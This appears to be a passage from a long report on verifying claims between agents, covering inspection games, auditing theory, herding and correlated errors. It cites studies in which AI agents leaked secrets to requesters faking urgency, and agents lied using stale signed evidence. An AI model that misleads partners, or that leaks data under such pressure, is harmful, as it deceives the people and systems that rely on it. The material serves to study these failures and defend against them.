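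After round 70 the partners returned only what they received. Within about three rounds, often before the rarer partners had shown any change, participants cut what they sent to their favorite and briefly sent slightly more to the other two. Trying neglected partners when a trusted one disappoints is a reasonable way to get new evidence, although participants in this experiment found no better partner by doing so.

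### Why trust is lost faster than it is gained

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how much a single success or failure changes people's trust in a program. Their 75 participants tried to recognize pictures with the help of a program that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. A correct recommendation raised the rating by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

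An agent that simply counted errors and successes would show the same pattern, so it need not be a bias. After eight clean claims and a uniform prior, p is 10%. A ninth clean claim lowers it to 9.1%, while an error raises it to 18.2%, a change nine times as large. An error moves the estimate (1 − p) / p times as far as a success does, because an error is more surprising when the partner is usually right. That ratio is about 2.3 for a partner that is right 70% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. The participants' ratio was around 3 and didn't differ significantly with the program's reliability. If anything, those with the best program reacted too little to its failures compared with its successes.

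*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation. Its 89 participants gave less weight to a program's advice when the program became less accurate, and did not fully restore that weight when its accuracy recovered. Love and colleagues point out that one bad recommendation contradicts the belief that an adviser is accurate, while a good one is compatible with the belief that it is erratic. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) offers a way to separate this effect from a real bias. Its model updates a person's trust in a robot by counting successes and failures, with a separate weight for each, and only a greater weight on failures would indicate bias.

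Unequal losses add a second asymmetry, which affects when an agent can stop checking. They don't change p, but they mean p must be very low before the agent can trust a claim. An agent that has seen 989 clean claims can stop checking addresses for the 1,000-dollar parcel. If a later spot check finds one error, the agent needs 1,978 clean claims in all before it can stop again. For the 31-dollar parcel, one error requires only 20 more clean claims. A cautious agent should therefore lose trust at once and regain it slowly, and more slowly when L is larger.

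Some of people's reactions are still hard to justify. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, participants who had first chosen the right picture lowered their trust by 5.0 points if the program's mistake led them to a wrong final answer, but by 3.7 if they ignored it and were right. The mistake was equally good evidence about the program in both cases. People's feelings may also change more slowly than their choices. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants' performance and reported reliance recovered after a period of AI errors, but their reported trust did not.

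The asymmetry isn't universal either. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* found that people invested more when a mean partner became average, but didn't invest less when a generous partner did. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews experiments in which people revised their predictions about badly behaved strangers faster than those about well-behaved ones. That is reasonable if they think bad behavior is more changeable, because old evidence about a changeable partner deserves less weight.

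By contrast, the meta-analysis *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* found that people who started with a bad impression of a partner's character changed their investments less over time. The difference may be that people could see the strangers' behavior whatever they thought of them, while a player who avoids a partner gets little evidence that the partner has improved. An agent that doesn't check claims misses both the correct ones it refuses and the errors in those it trusts. An agent that has stopped accepting a partner's claims may therefore gain from checking one occasionally, especially if many more will follow.

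## Partners who have a reason to mislead

A tired teammate makes about as many mistakes whether or not anyone checks, so an agent can estimate p, the chance that a claim is false, by counting mistakes. But a partner who gains from false claims can watch how often the agent checks and lie when it expects to get away with it, so p depends on the agent's own checking.

### The inspection game

Suppose a partner supplies the delivery addresses for parcels worth 100 dollars each. It can give an accomplice's address instead of the customer's, and it gains 25 dollars if the parcel goes there. A check costs the agent 1 dollar, always exposes a false address and supplies the right one. The partner has left a 75-dollar deposit, which it loses if a check exposes a lie.

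If the agent trusts every address, the partner should always lie. But then the agent should check every address. The partner would stop lying, the checks would waste money, and the agent would go back to trusting. Game theorists call this the inspection game. In its only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone, both sides choose at random.

Let b be the partner's gain from an unchecked lie, f its loss if a check exposes the lie, and q the probability that the agent checks. On average a lie earns the partner (1 − q) × b − q × f, while honesty earns nothing. If a lie earned more than nothing, the partner would always lie, and if it earned less, the partner never would. In equilibrium it earns exactly nothing, which gives

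q = b / (b + f).

The agent loses p × L on average by trusting and c by checking. These must also be equal, so

p = c / L.

With the figures above, the agent checks 25% of addresses and the partner lies about 1% of them. That 1% is also the error rate below which an agent facing honest mistakes should drop this check, because the partner lies as often as it can without making it worthwhile to check every address.

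The penalty f doesn't appear in the formula for p. If the deposit rises to 225 dollars, the agent checks less often, but the partner lies just as often. This is because the partner's lying rate has to keep the agent undecided between trusting and checking, and the agent's costs haven't changed. If the partner lied less than 1% of the time, the agent would stop checking, and the partner would again gain by lying.

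| Situation | Addresses checked | False addresses | Agent's average cost per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 25% | 1% | $1.00 |
| Deposit rises to $225 | 10% | 1% | $1.00 |
| A stolen parcel brings $75 | 50% | 1% | $1.00 |
| A check costs 10 cents | 25% | 0.1% | $0.10 |

With the larger deposit, the agent spends 15 cents less per address on checks but loses 15 cents more to lies it doesn't catch, so it saves no money. Cheaper checks help much more, because the partner then has to lie less often to keep the agent undecided about whether to check.

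These predictions describe where the two sides end up. Just after a penalty rises, lying is no longer worthwhile at the old checking rate, so partners may well lie less until the agent notices and checks less often.

### Fixing the checking rate in advance

The result changes if the agent can commit to a checking rate and the partner believes it. If that rate is slightly above 25%, the partner loses by lying and stops. The agent then pays about 25 cents per address instead of a dollar. Heavier penalties now lower that cost, and a deposit of 225 dollars would cut it to about 10 cents.

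A promise to check is hard to keep. Once the partner is honest, checks find nothing, and an agent that secretly skips them saves money until the partner finds out. One solution is to have someone with different incentives do the checking. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government that hands tax audits to a manager with a simple incentive scheme can do as well as if it had committed to an audit policy. A program might commit more easily than a government if its partner can read the code that chooses what to check.

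A rate just above the minimum can also fail if the agent underestimates what the partner gains by lying. If the partner can get 30 dollars for a parcel instead of 25, the rate needed is 28.6%. An agent that checks only 26% of addresses will then be lied to every time and lose about three-quarters of its parcels. Checking half the addresses costs an average of only 50 cents per address and deters any partner that gains less than 75 dollars from a lie. The margin should be wider still when a single undetected lie could be fatal. A partner with nothing to forfeit, such as a program that can start again under a new name, has f = 0, and the agent has to check everything it says.

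Errors in the check also increase how often the agent has to check, because they punish honest partners. If the check is right nine times in ten and a false alarm also costs the partner its deposit, the agent has to check about 30% of addresses. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, likewise find that noisy checks make it much harder to get truthful reports with few checks.

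Spot checks between language models have been tested less rigorously than it may seem. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades to another, which audited 30% of them. The paper's condition for deterrence has the same form as b / (b + f), apart from a small payoff deduction for writing an explanation. The table shows the audit rate this condition requires in each of the paper's three settings.

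| Gain from a bad approval | Penalty if caught | Audit rate needed | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

The actual audit rate of 30% was too low to make lying unprofitable in the first two settings, yet almost no bad trades got through. In the first setting, their share stayed below 1% even without audits. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to deterrence, but a simpler explanation is that the proposing model seldom tried to cheat.

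### Checking the claims that favor the speaker

This report has so far treated every claim as equally suspicious, but a partner usually gains from false claims in one direction only. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, uses this to explain why loans take the form they do. A borrower runs a project and is the only one who can see its return, though a costly audit would reveal it perfectly. Before the project starts, the borrower and lender agree which returns will lead to an audit and how much the borrower will pay in each case. After seeing the return, the borrower decides whether to ask for an audit.

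The payment has to be the same for all returns that don't lead to an audit, because otherwise the borrower would always make the smallest payment. The borrower must also pay less after an audit, even counting the audit's cost, or they would never ask for one. Townsend proves that, under some further assumptions, the best contract requires audits only for returns below a cutoff. This is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either pays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and lets the lender inspect the books. It is also an insurance policy with a deductible, since the insurer investigates only when a customer reports a large loss.

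Townsend then shows that the lender doesn't need to audit every bad report. Suppose a project returns 200 or 50, and the borrower owes 100 after a good result and 40 after a bad one. A borrower who has 200 and reports 50 saves 60 if nobody audits. If an audit exposes the lie, the lender can take all 200, which is 100 more than the honest payment. So b is 60 and f is 100, and auditing a random 37.5% of bad reports is enough. A borrower who dislikes risk can be deterred with even fewer audits. Townsend calls the advantage of random audits a major criticism of his own result about fixed audits. But random audits depend on the lender's commitment to carry them out, because a lender who knows that borrowers are honest would rather not pay for any.

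The abstract of Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) describes the best schemes for someone who demands payment from a person of unknown wealth. The person reports their wealth, and the more they report, the more they pay and the less likely they are to be audited. Some people get a rebate after an audit. A rebate for honesty widens the gap between what an honest person and a liar can expect from an audit, so it can replace a heavier penalty when the liar has nothing more to lose. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) narrows this family of schemes without excluding the best one.

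Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider someone with a single prize to give, such as a funding agency with one grant. Every researcher wants the grant, and each knows how much the agency would gain by funding them. The agency can pay to check their claims about this gain, but it can't charge or fine anyone. Its best policy is to choose one researcher as the favorite and set a threshold. If everyone else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favorite gets the grant without a check. Otherwise the agency checks the researcher whose claim minus checking cost is highest, who may be the favorite, and funds them if the claim is true.

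For example, suppose two researchers are each worth between 0 and 100 to the agency, with every value equally likely, and a check costs 8. The agency should fund the favorite unless the other researcher claims at least 40. If that claim is exactly 40, checking the higher claim brings in 58 on average, or 50 after paying for the check, the same as the favorite's average value without a check.

| Policy | Average value after paying for checks |
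|---|---|
| Fund either researcher without checking | 50.0 |
| Always check the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Favorite, with a threshold claim of 40 | 60.8 |

Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a high claim wins the grant only if it passes a check. The favorite can win without being checked, but that depends only on what the rival claims, and the rival has no reason to claim too little. Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that a researcher who is expensive to check is more likely to be the right favorite. Favoring that researcher lets the agency avoid its most expensive checks, though it may seem unfair to the others.

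An agency that can check candidates' claims only after awarding a prize, and can impose only a limited penalty for lying, has to accept worse choices. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) show in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* that when there are many candidates, the agency should shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draw the winner at random. Weak candidates then have some chance of winning honestly, so they have less reason to lie.

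### A clean record from a hostile partner

An agent that can't punish a partner may still be able to stop dealing with it, so a partner that wants more business has a reason to be honest. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies an agent that doesn't know a partner's motives and can learn about them only from what the partner does. A hostile partner may give accurate information for a long time because this makes the agent rely on it. It deceives the agent when a single betrayal is worth more to it than continued trust.

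Suppose the partner earns a 2-dollar fee for each correct address, and the work has a 5% chance of ending after each one. An honest partner can then expect 2 / 0.05 = 40 dollars in fees, including the current one. If the agent never checks, but would discover a theft afterwards and end the relationship, a hostile partner should steal any parcel that would bring it more than 40 dollars, unless it expects a much more valuable one later. If it knows that the current job is the last, it should steal anything that would bring it more than 2 dollars.

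A possible motive to mislead weakens the case for trusting a partner with a long record. If the partner makes only honest mistakes, 989 correct claims are enough for the agent to stop checking the address for a 1,000-dollar parcel. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the partner is hostile and is waiting for a parcel this valuable. If all 989 claims were about leaflets, a hostile partner would have told the truth every time, so the record is almost no evidence against hostility. However many leaflet addresses were correct, the chance that the next address is false stays at about 1%, ten times the level at which the agent can stop checking.

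A spotless record can even be a sign that a partner is hostile. Suppose a friendly partner gets one address in 1,000 wrong, while a hostile one makes no mistakes because it double-checks everything to protect its reputation. The friendly partner has only a 37% chance of getting 989 addresses right, so a clean record of that length raises the probability that the partner is hostile from 1% to 2.6%.

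A true claim is good evidence of honesty only when the partner would have gained from lying. If a hostile partner would have lied about a certain parcel half the time, one true claim about it lowers the chance that the partner is hostile from 1% to about 0.5%, a larger drop than the 989 leaflets produced. The agent should therefore record both whether each claim was true and how tempting a lie would have been. It can gather this evidence safely by checking valuable parcels without telling the partner. The checks should be secret because a hostile partner that expects one will tell the truth anyway.

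The agent can also limit its losses by starting with small stakes and raising them slowly, though a patient enemy can wait until the stakes are high before misleading it. It matters who sets the stakes. Atakan et al. (2020) give the example of an investor who decides how much to save before hearing a financial adviser's recommendation. In another example, the adviser controls the stakes by choosing the investment opportunities. A hostile adviser with that control could arrange a large, tempting deal instead of waiting for one.

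### Trust and leaks between AI agents

A misleading request can do as much harm as a false report. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,488 conversations in which one AI agent asked for help from another that held sensitive data, such as passwords or salaries. They set the second agent's trust in the first to low, default or high, and counted how often it revealed more than the task required.

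| Model | Leaks at low trust | Leaks at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues report that more trusting agents also completed more tasks. But the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, are identical to its leak rates, so the evidence that trust helps is much weaker than the evidence that it does harm. Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to leaks 41% of the time, compared with 20% for openly malicious ones, which suggests that a deceiver would succeed more often by claiming an emergency than by attacking openly.

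Two defenses helped at high trust. Splitting the sensitive data among several agents cut Llama-3-8B's leaks from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent to supervise cut them to 36%. At low trust, however, splitting the data raised the model's leaks from 5% to 15%, partly because Xu and colleagues counted the extra messages between agents as slight exposures.

### Evidence that comes with the message

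Since the partner in the inspection game lies at a rate of c / L, making checks easier reduces lying, but making penalties heavier doesn't. The sender can make a claim easier to check by attaching evidence. A digital signature alone isn't enough, because it shows who sent a message, not whether the message is true.

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, presents a system of "proof-carrying messages" for AI agents. Suppose one agent asks another to refund 120 dollars and adds that a manager, Alice, has approved it. In Ghosh's system, a separate signing service records approvals and the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't edit. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, along with a short mathematical proof that they are in the log. The receiver can then check them without contacting anyone, and each claim gets one of three verdicts:

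- **Proven:** a valid record, written by something other than the sender, shows what the claim states.
- **Unproven:** the sender attached no evidence, the only evidence is its own report, or the receiver can't tell whether a record matches the claim.
- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, the evidence is invalid, or the records don't support the claim.

The middle verdict separates a lack of evidence from evidence of a lie. If an honest sender leaves out its records, the receiver still has an unchecked claim.

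Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, including 712 lies. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643, and one using plain Agent2Agent, a common standard for messages between agents, accepted all 712. Verification usually took about a millisecond, though an honest sender has to wait about a second for the log to produce its proof. Of 78 honest claims with good evidence, 76 were proven. In the other two, the agent truthfully claimed to have reached a website, but the site had returned an error, which the system treated as a failure.

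All 10 accepted lies used evidence that was out of date. In five, the sender cited a test pass from before someone changed the code and the program began to fail. The other five cited a file that the agent had since overwritten. The records were genuine, but they prove only that something happened, not that nothing has happened since, and the sender chooses which ones to show. A receiver can reduce this problem by refusing old evidence, or any evidence from before the last change it knows about.

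The 1.4% of lies that got through is a share of Ghosh's own list, so it is weak evidence of how often a determined liar would succeed. A partner who adapts to the receiver's policy would send out-of-date evidence every time, or look for a kind of lie that isn't on the list. An earlier version of the system had such a gap, and accepted Alice's approval of a 5-dollar refund as support for a 50-dollar one.

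The system also covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. Even a proven claim that tests passed doesn't show that they were the right tests. If an attacker took control of the signing service, every receiver that relied on it could accept the same lie. A log of a program's actions also couldn't show a rescuer that a passage is clear.

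### Replaying part of a computation

A partner may also lie about how it produced an answer. If a customer pays for the output of an expensive language model, the seller can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. The customer could check by running the expensive model and comparing the results, but that would cost as much as doing the work without the seller.

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes checking a language model's answer by repeating only part of the work. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and with identical settings, software and hardware it always produces the same text from the same prompt. The checker gives its own copy of the model the original prompt and the answer up to some point, has it write the next part, and compares that with the same part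 of the original answer. In their test, generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds and checking the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth as long.

This works well if the seller has used the wrong model throughout, since a check of almost any part should reveal it. It is less efficient if someone has altered only a small part of the answer. Chong and colleagues consider an answer in 20 segments, two of them altered, and ten checkers who each choose one segment at random. Together the checkers have a 65% chance of finding an alteration, which is enough to deter a partner whose penalty if caught is a little over half its gain. But the ten checks take about 20 seconds of computing in total, and a single checker could repeat the whole answer in 32 seconds and be certain. One checker who spent the same 20 seconds on ten different segments would also do better than the ten, with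 a 76% chance, because independent checkers sometimes choose the same segment.

The method also needs identical hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of graphics processor and checked it on another, tiny rounding differences made honest output fail. An honest partner with different hardware would therefore appear to be lying. A matching replay shows that the named model wrote the text, but the model may still have been wrong.

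## Groups: who does the checking, and what agreement is worth

When several agents rely on the same claim, a single check can protect all of them. Each agent is therefore better off leaving the check to another, but if they all do this, nobody checks.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which any one player can benefit the whole group by making a personal sacrifice, and everyone loses if nobody does. A player does best to volunteer if nobody else will, and to hold back if somebody else will.

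Suppose a group of agents share a claim that has a 10% chance of being false, and each loses 100 dollars if the group acts on it and it is false. Any agent can make a perfect check for 1 dollar and tell the others, who can then drop a false claim at no cost. An agent on its own should check, because that saves 10 dollars on average. In a group where agents can't see each other's choices, there is an equilibrium in which they all check with the same probability. Each must then expect to lose as much by waiting as by checking, so the chance that none of the others checks is

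c / (p × L).

This is 10% here, however large the group is.

| Agents in the group | Chance that each one checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 54% | 2.1 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

Larger groups usually pay for more checks than they need, but they also act without any check more often. Each agent expects to lose 1 dollar, the same amount it would pay to check every claim itself, so it gains nothing from having partners. If ten agents took turns checking, each would pay an average of 10 cents.

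*Let George Do It* quotes the economist Mancur Olson, who concluded in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing the best amount of a shared good. The table fits that conclusion, but people don't follow the equilibrium closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. In the smallest groups, but not in larger ones, a higher cost made people less likely to volunteer. Their willingness to volunteer didn't steadily rise or fall with group size.

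### When the volunteer may die

Volunteering to test a claim can be fatal. Suppose four agents have a plan for escaping a building, and the plan is wrong with probability p. Anyone who tries it dies if it is wrong. If nobody tries it, one of the four dies at random. This simplified model has a single round, no communication, and agents that care only about their own survival.

A volunteer dies with probability p. An agent that holds back dies only if the other three also hold back and it is then the one of the four that dies, which has a 1 in 4 chance. In the symmetric equilibrium these two risks are equal, so the probability that the other three all hold back is 4p.

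If p is 5%, that chance is 20%. Each agent then volunteers about 42% of the time, nobody acts in about 12% of rounds, and each agent has a 5% chance of dying. Drawing lots to choose one volunteer would cut each agent's risk to 1.25%.

If p is above 25%, nobody volunteers, because trying the plan is more dangerous than waiting even when everyone else waits too, so one agent is certain to die. A single volunteer would be better for the group at any p below 100%. For example, at p = 50% the group would lose half an agent on average instead of one.

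Whether drawing lots works also depends on p. At 5%, the agent that draws the short straw has good reason to go because backing out would raise its risk to 25%. At 50%, backing out would halve its risk, so the group needs some way to enforce the result.

Checking the plan first can make agents willing to volunteer. Suppose p is 30%, so nobody volunteers and each agent has a 25% chance of dying. A check that is right nine times in ten would confirm the plan 66% of the time, lowering p to 4.5%. If everyone sees the result, agents will then often volunteer, and each one's risk will also be 4.5%. If the check warns against the plan, nobody volunteers and the risk stays at 25%. On average, the check cuts each agent's risk from 25% to 11.5%. Each agent gets this benefit whoever does the check, so they face another volunteer's dilemma over who should do it.

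### The verifier's dilemma

A similar problem arises in blockchains, which are public records of transactions that many computers keep jointly without a central authority. Computers called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and receives a payment. The other miners are supposed to check the new block before they build on it, but nobody pays them to check. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners have a strong incentive to accept blocks without checking them.

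Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain that a miner that checks a block falls behind in the race to add the next one, while a miner that doesn't may waste its work on a block that the others reject. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) notes that larger blocks make the problem worse because they contain more transactions to check.

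Suppose checking a block takes 1% of the time between blocks, and building on an invalid block wastes all of that time. A miner then gains by skipping the check whenever fewer than 1 block in 100 is invalid. If most miners check, invalid blocks earn nothing and are therefore rare, so each miner has little reason to keep checking.

On 4 July 2015, a small miner added an invalid block to the Bitcoin blockchain. Miners with about half the network's computing power weren't fully checking blocks, and the invalid chain grew to six blocks in under two hours. Teutsch and Reitwießner regard this as a case of the verifier's dilemma.

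Agents paid to check can take the money and approve everything without looking. If they are paid only for the errors they find, they have little reason to check when errors are so rare that nobody expects to find one. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore propose planting errors. In TrueBit, their system for buying computation from strangers, the agent that does the work must submit a wrong answer in about 1 task in 1,000, and anyone who reports a planted error wins a jackpot.

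The jackpot has to be large. If a check costs 1 dollar, an agent that checks every task needs at least 1,000 dollars per planted error to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to fund the system. Paying that much would make little sense for a customer that could repeat the work itself. They also call the jackpots the system's "Achilles' heel", since people will look for ways to win them without checking anything.

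TrueBit settles disputes with less computation. If a checker disagrees with an answer, the two sides compare their records of the computation at several points to find the first one where they differ. They repeat this within the disputed stretch until only one step remains. If each round halves the stretch, narrowing a million steps to one takes about 20 rounds. The other participants need to check only that step, which is too little work to be worth skipping.

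Planted errors can also help a group measure r, the reliability of its checks, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. But if acting on a false claim could be fatal, the group must withdraw each planted error before anyone acts on it.

### Information cascades

Agents can also avoid checking a claim themselves by copying those who decided before them. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, model agents that decide one after another. In an information cascade, an agent that has seen the earlier choices does best to follow them, regardless of its own information.

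Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and trusting a false claim is as bad as refusing a true one. Each agent receives a private report that is right 70% of the time. The agent can see what earlier agents chose, but not their reports. If its evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own report.

The first two agents each follow their own report. If both trust the claim, the third agent should trust it too, even if its own report is a warning, because two confirmations outweigh one warning. Later agents then can't infer the third agent's report from its choice, so they are all in the same position it was.

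The first two reports are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two agents start again. So 15.5% of cascades (9 out of 58) lead to the wrong choice. However many agents join the cascade, their agreement is no better evidence than two reports. By contrast, the majority of 101 independent reports would be wrong less than once in 10,000.

The outcome is worse if agents have to pay for their reports. Even a report that contradicted the first agent's choice would only bring the second agent to even odds, so the second agent gains nothing by buying one. The same is true for everyone after it. The whole group then relies on the first agent's report and is wrong 30% of the time. Each agent reasons soundly but ignores the value its evidence would have for the others.

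Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. A published contrary report from a source that is right nine times in ten outweighs the two reports behind the cascade, so the next agent should follow its own report again. If that report also contradicts the cascade, the agent switches, and everyone after it should do the same. A group can avoid the problem by collecting some reports before anyone sees what the others chose. With 11 reports collected this way, the majority would be wrong 7.8% of the time, about half as often as a cascade.

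### Herding among language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow one another in this way. It adapted the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and one did not.

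In the new experiment, agents read lyrics instead of hearing music. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four songs to read, and decided whether to recommend each one. Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate populations for each of 13 models:

- **Independent:** one population of 1,440 agents that saw no recommendation counts.
- **Weak influence:** eight populations of 720 agents that saw the counts, with the titles in random order.
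- **Strong influence:** eight populations of 720 agents that saw the counts, with the most recommended titles first.

There were 168,480 agents in all. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations with its share in the independent population. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, weighted by the shares under influence. It is zero if influence doesn't change any song's share.

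On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. The models did not consistently correct early mistakes, while people in the original experiment tended to. In 15 of that experiment's 16 markets, later downloads matched independent tastes more closely than earlier ones did.

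The models differed greatly. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. More capable models generally diverged less, so the averages may exaggerate the problem for the strongest current models.

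The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs, downloaded rather than recommended them, and could sample as many as they liked. Some of the divergence came from letting agents read only four songs. An agent couldn't recommend a song it hadn't read, so popular titles took attention away from the rest. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs, the divergence fell, though the main pattern remained.

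The task was also a matter of taste in songs, with no correct choice, so the experiment can't show how often herding would lead agents to accept a false claim. It does show that a large number of recommendations may reflect a few early choices. Agents checking a fact might pay more attention to their own evidence, but the receiving models that Gong and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers after a single message.

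### When agreement deserves suspicion

Agents may also agree because they all relied on the same faulty source, even if none of them saw the others' answers. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, models this mathematically, with nine workers voting on a yes-or-no question. Each worker normally errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a misleading document that all nine have read, raises each worker's error rate to 80%.

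Shared failures raise the majority's error rate from 1.96% to 11.57%. The group can lower that rate by asking a verifier that is wrong only 2% of the time, but it may not have the resources to check every case.

In this version of the model, checking close votes first prevents more errors than checking cases at random. If the verifier decides all votes of 5–4 and 6–3, it checks about 26% of cases and the error rate falls to 7.93%. The same number of random checks would lower it only to 9.06%.

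The result changes if workers err 90% of the time during a shared failure. Checking close votes then leaves an error rate of 9.98%, which is worse than the 9.41% left by random checks. The best policy ranks cases by how much a check would reduce the expected error. It checks unanimous votes first and brings the rate down to 6.73%.

The table shows why. It gives the chance that the majority is wrong for each possible vote, before any check.

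| Vote | Workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Workers err 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

In 10,000 cases, ordinary and failed, all nine workers agree on the right answer about 1,208 times. If each worker errs 80% of the time in a shared failure, they also agree on the wrong answer about 134 times, so 10% of unanimous votes are wrong. If each errs 90% of the time, they agree on the wrong answer about 387 times, and 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. At the 90% error rate, a 6–3 vote is the most reliable, because workers who had all read the same misleading document would probably have agreed more.

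These error rates matter most when a mistake can be fatal. With no time to look, the rescuer should go through the passage only if the chance of danger is below 6%. If the passage was as likely to be clear as dangerous before anyone reported, the rescuer should go round even if nine colleagues with these error rates all called it clear.

A verifier is much less useful if it relies on the same source as the workers. If, during a shared failure, workers err 80% of the time and the verifier always errs, checking every case raises the error rate slightly, from 11.57% to 11.80%. Checking only 5–4 votes lowers the rate to 10.39%, because those votes more often result from ordinary mistakes, which the verifier can correct.

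Krishnamaneni didn't test real language models, and assumed that all workers are equally skilled and all checks cost the same. A group can't tell from the votes alone which column of the table applies to it. Krishnamaneni recommends checking a sample of cases at every level of agreement against trusted answers. A group that examines only its disagreements would never discover that its unanimous votes were often wrong.

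### How errors spread through a team

How a team shares information also affects which errors survive. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025.

| Structure | How the agents work together | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error amplification |
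|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | a coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | a coordinator checks the work, and agents also message each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

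The last column estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused. The figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they make 17 times as many errors as a single agent. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed at 53.4%. The other three structures failed almost exactly as often as a single agent. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification by itself had no significant effect on performance.

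The results still suggest that agents do better when something in the team compares their answers. Teams with a coordinator or a debate completed 8 to 11 percentage points more of their tasks than teams whose agents worked independently. But on average they did no better than a single agent and took about four to six times as many turns. For many tasks, that would be more checking than necessary.

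The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, centralized teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, because different agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. Single agents did better in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, scoring 56.8% against 28.2% for centralized teams. Each step in that task depended on the one before, and agents in teams spent much of their effort on messages about work that one agent could have done alone.

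Giving a coordinator the job of checking makes one agent responsible for it. But every answer passes through the coordinator, so its mistakes can affect the whole team. A large team may also have several levels of coordinators, and information can get lost between them.

Krishnamaneni gives an example with nine workers in three branches, where each branch leader reports only whether most of its workers voted yes. If two branches have two yes votes each and the third has none, two of the three leaders report yes and the answer is yes, although only four of the nine workers voted for it. Without shared failures, the error rate is 3.02% with this method, compared with 1.96% for a full vote. If each leader instead passes on the number of yes votes, the result is the same as a full vote, and the top coordinator still receives only three messages. Leaders should also report where their workers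 got their evidence, because the vote count doesn't show whether the workers all relied on the same document.

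## AI agents in a survival game with paid checks

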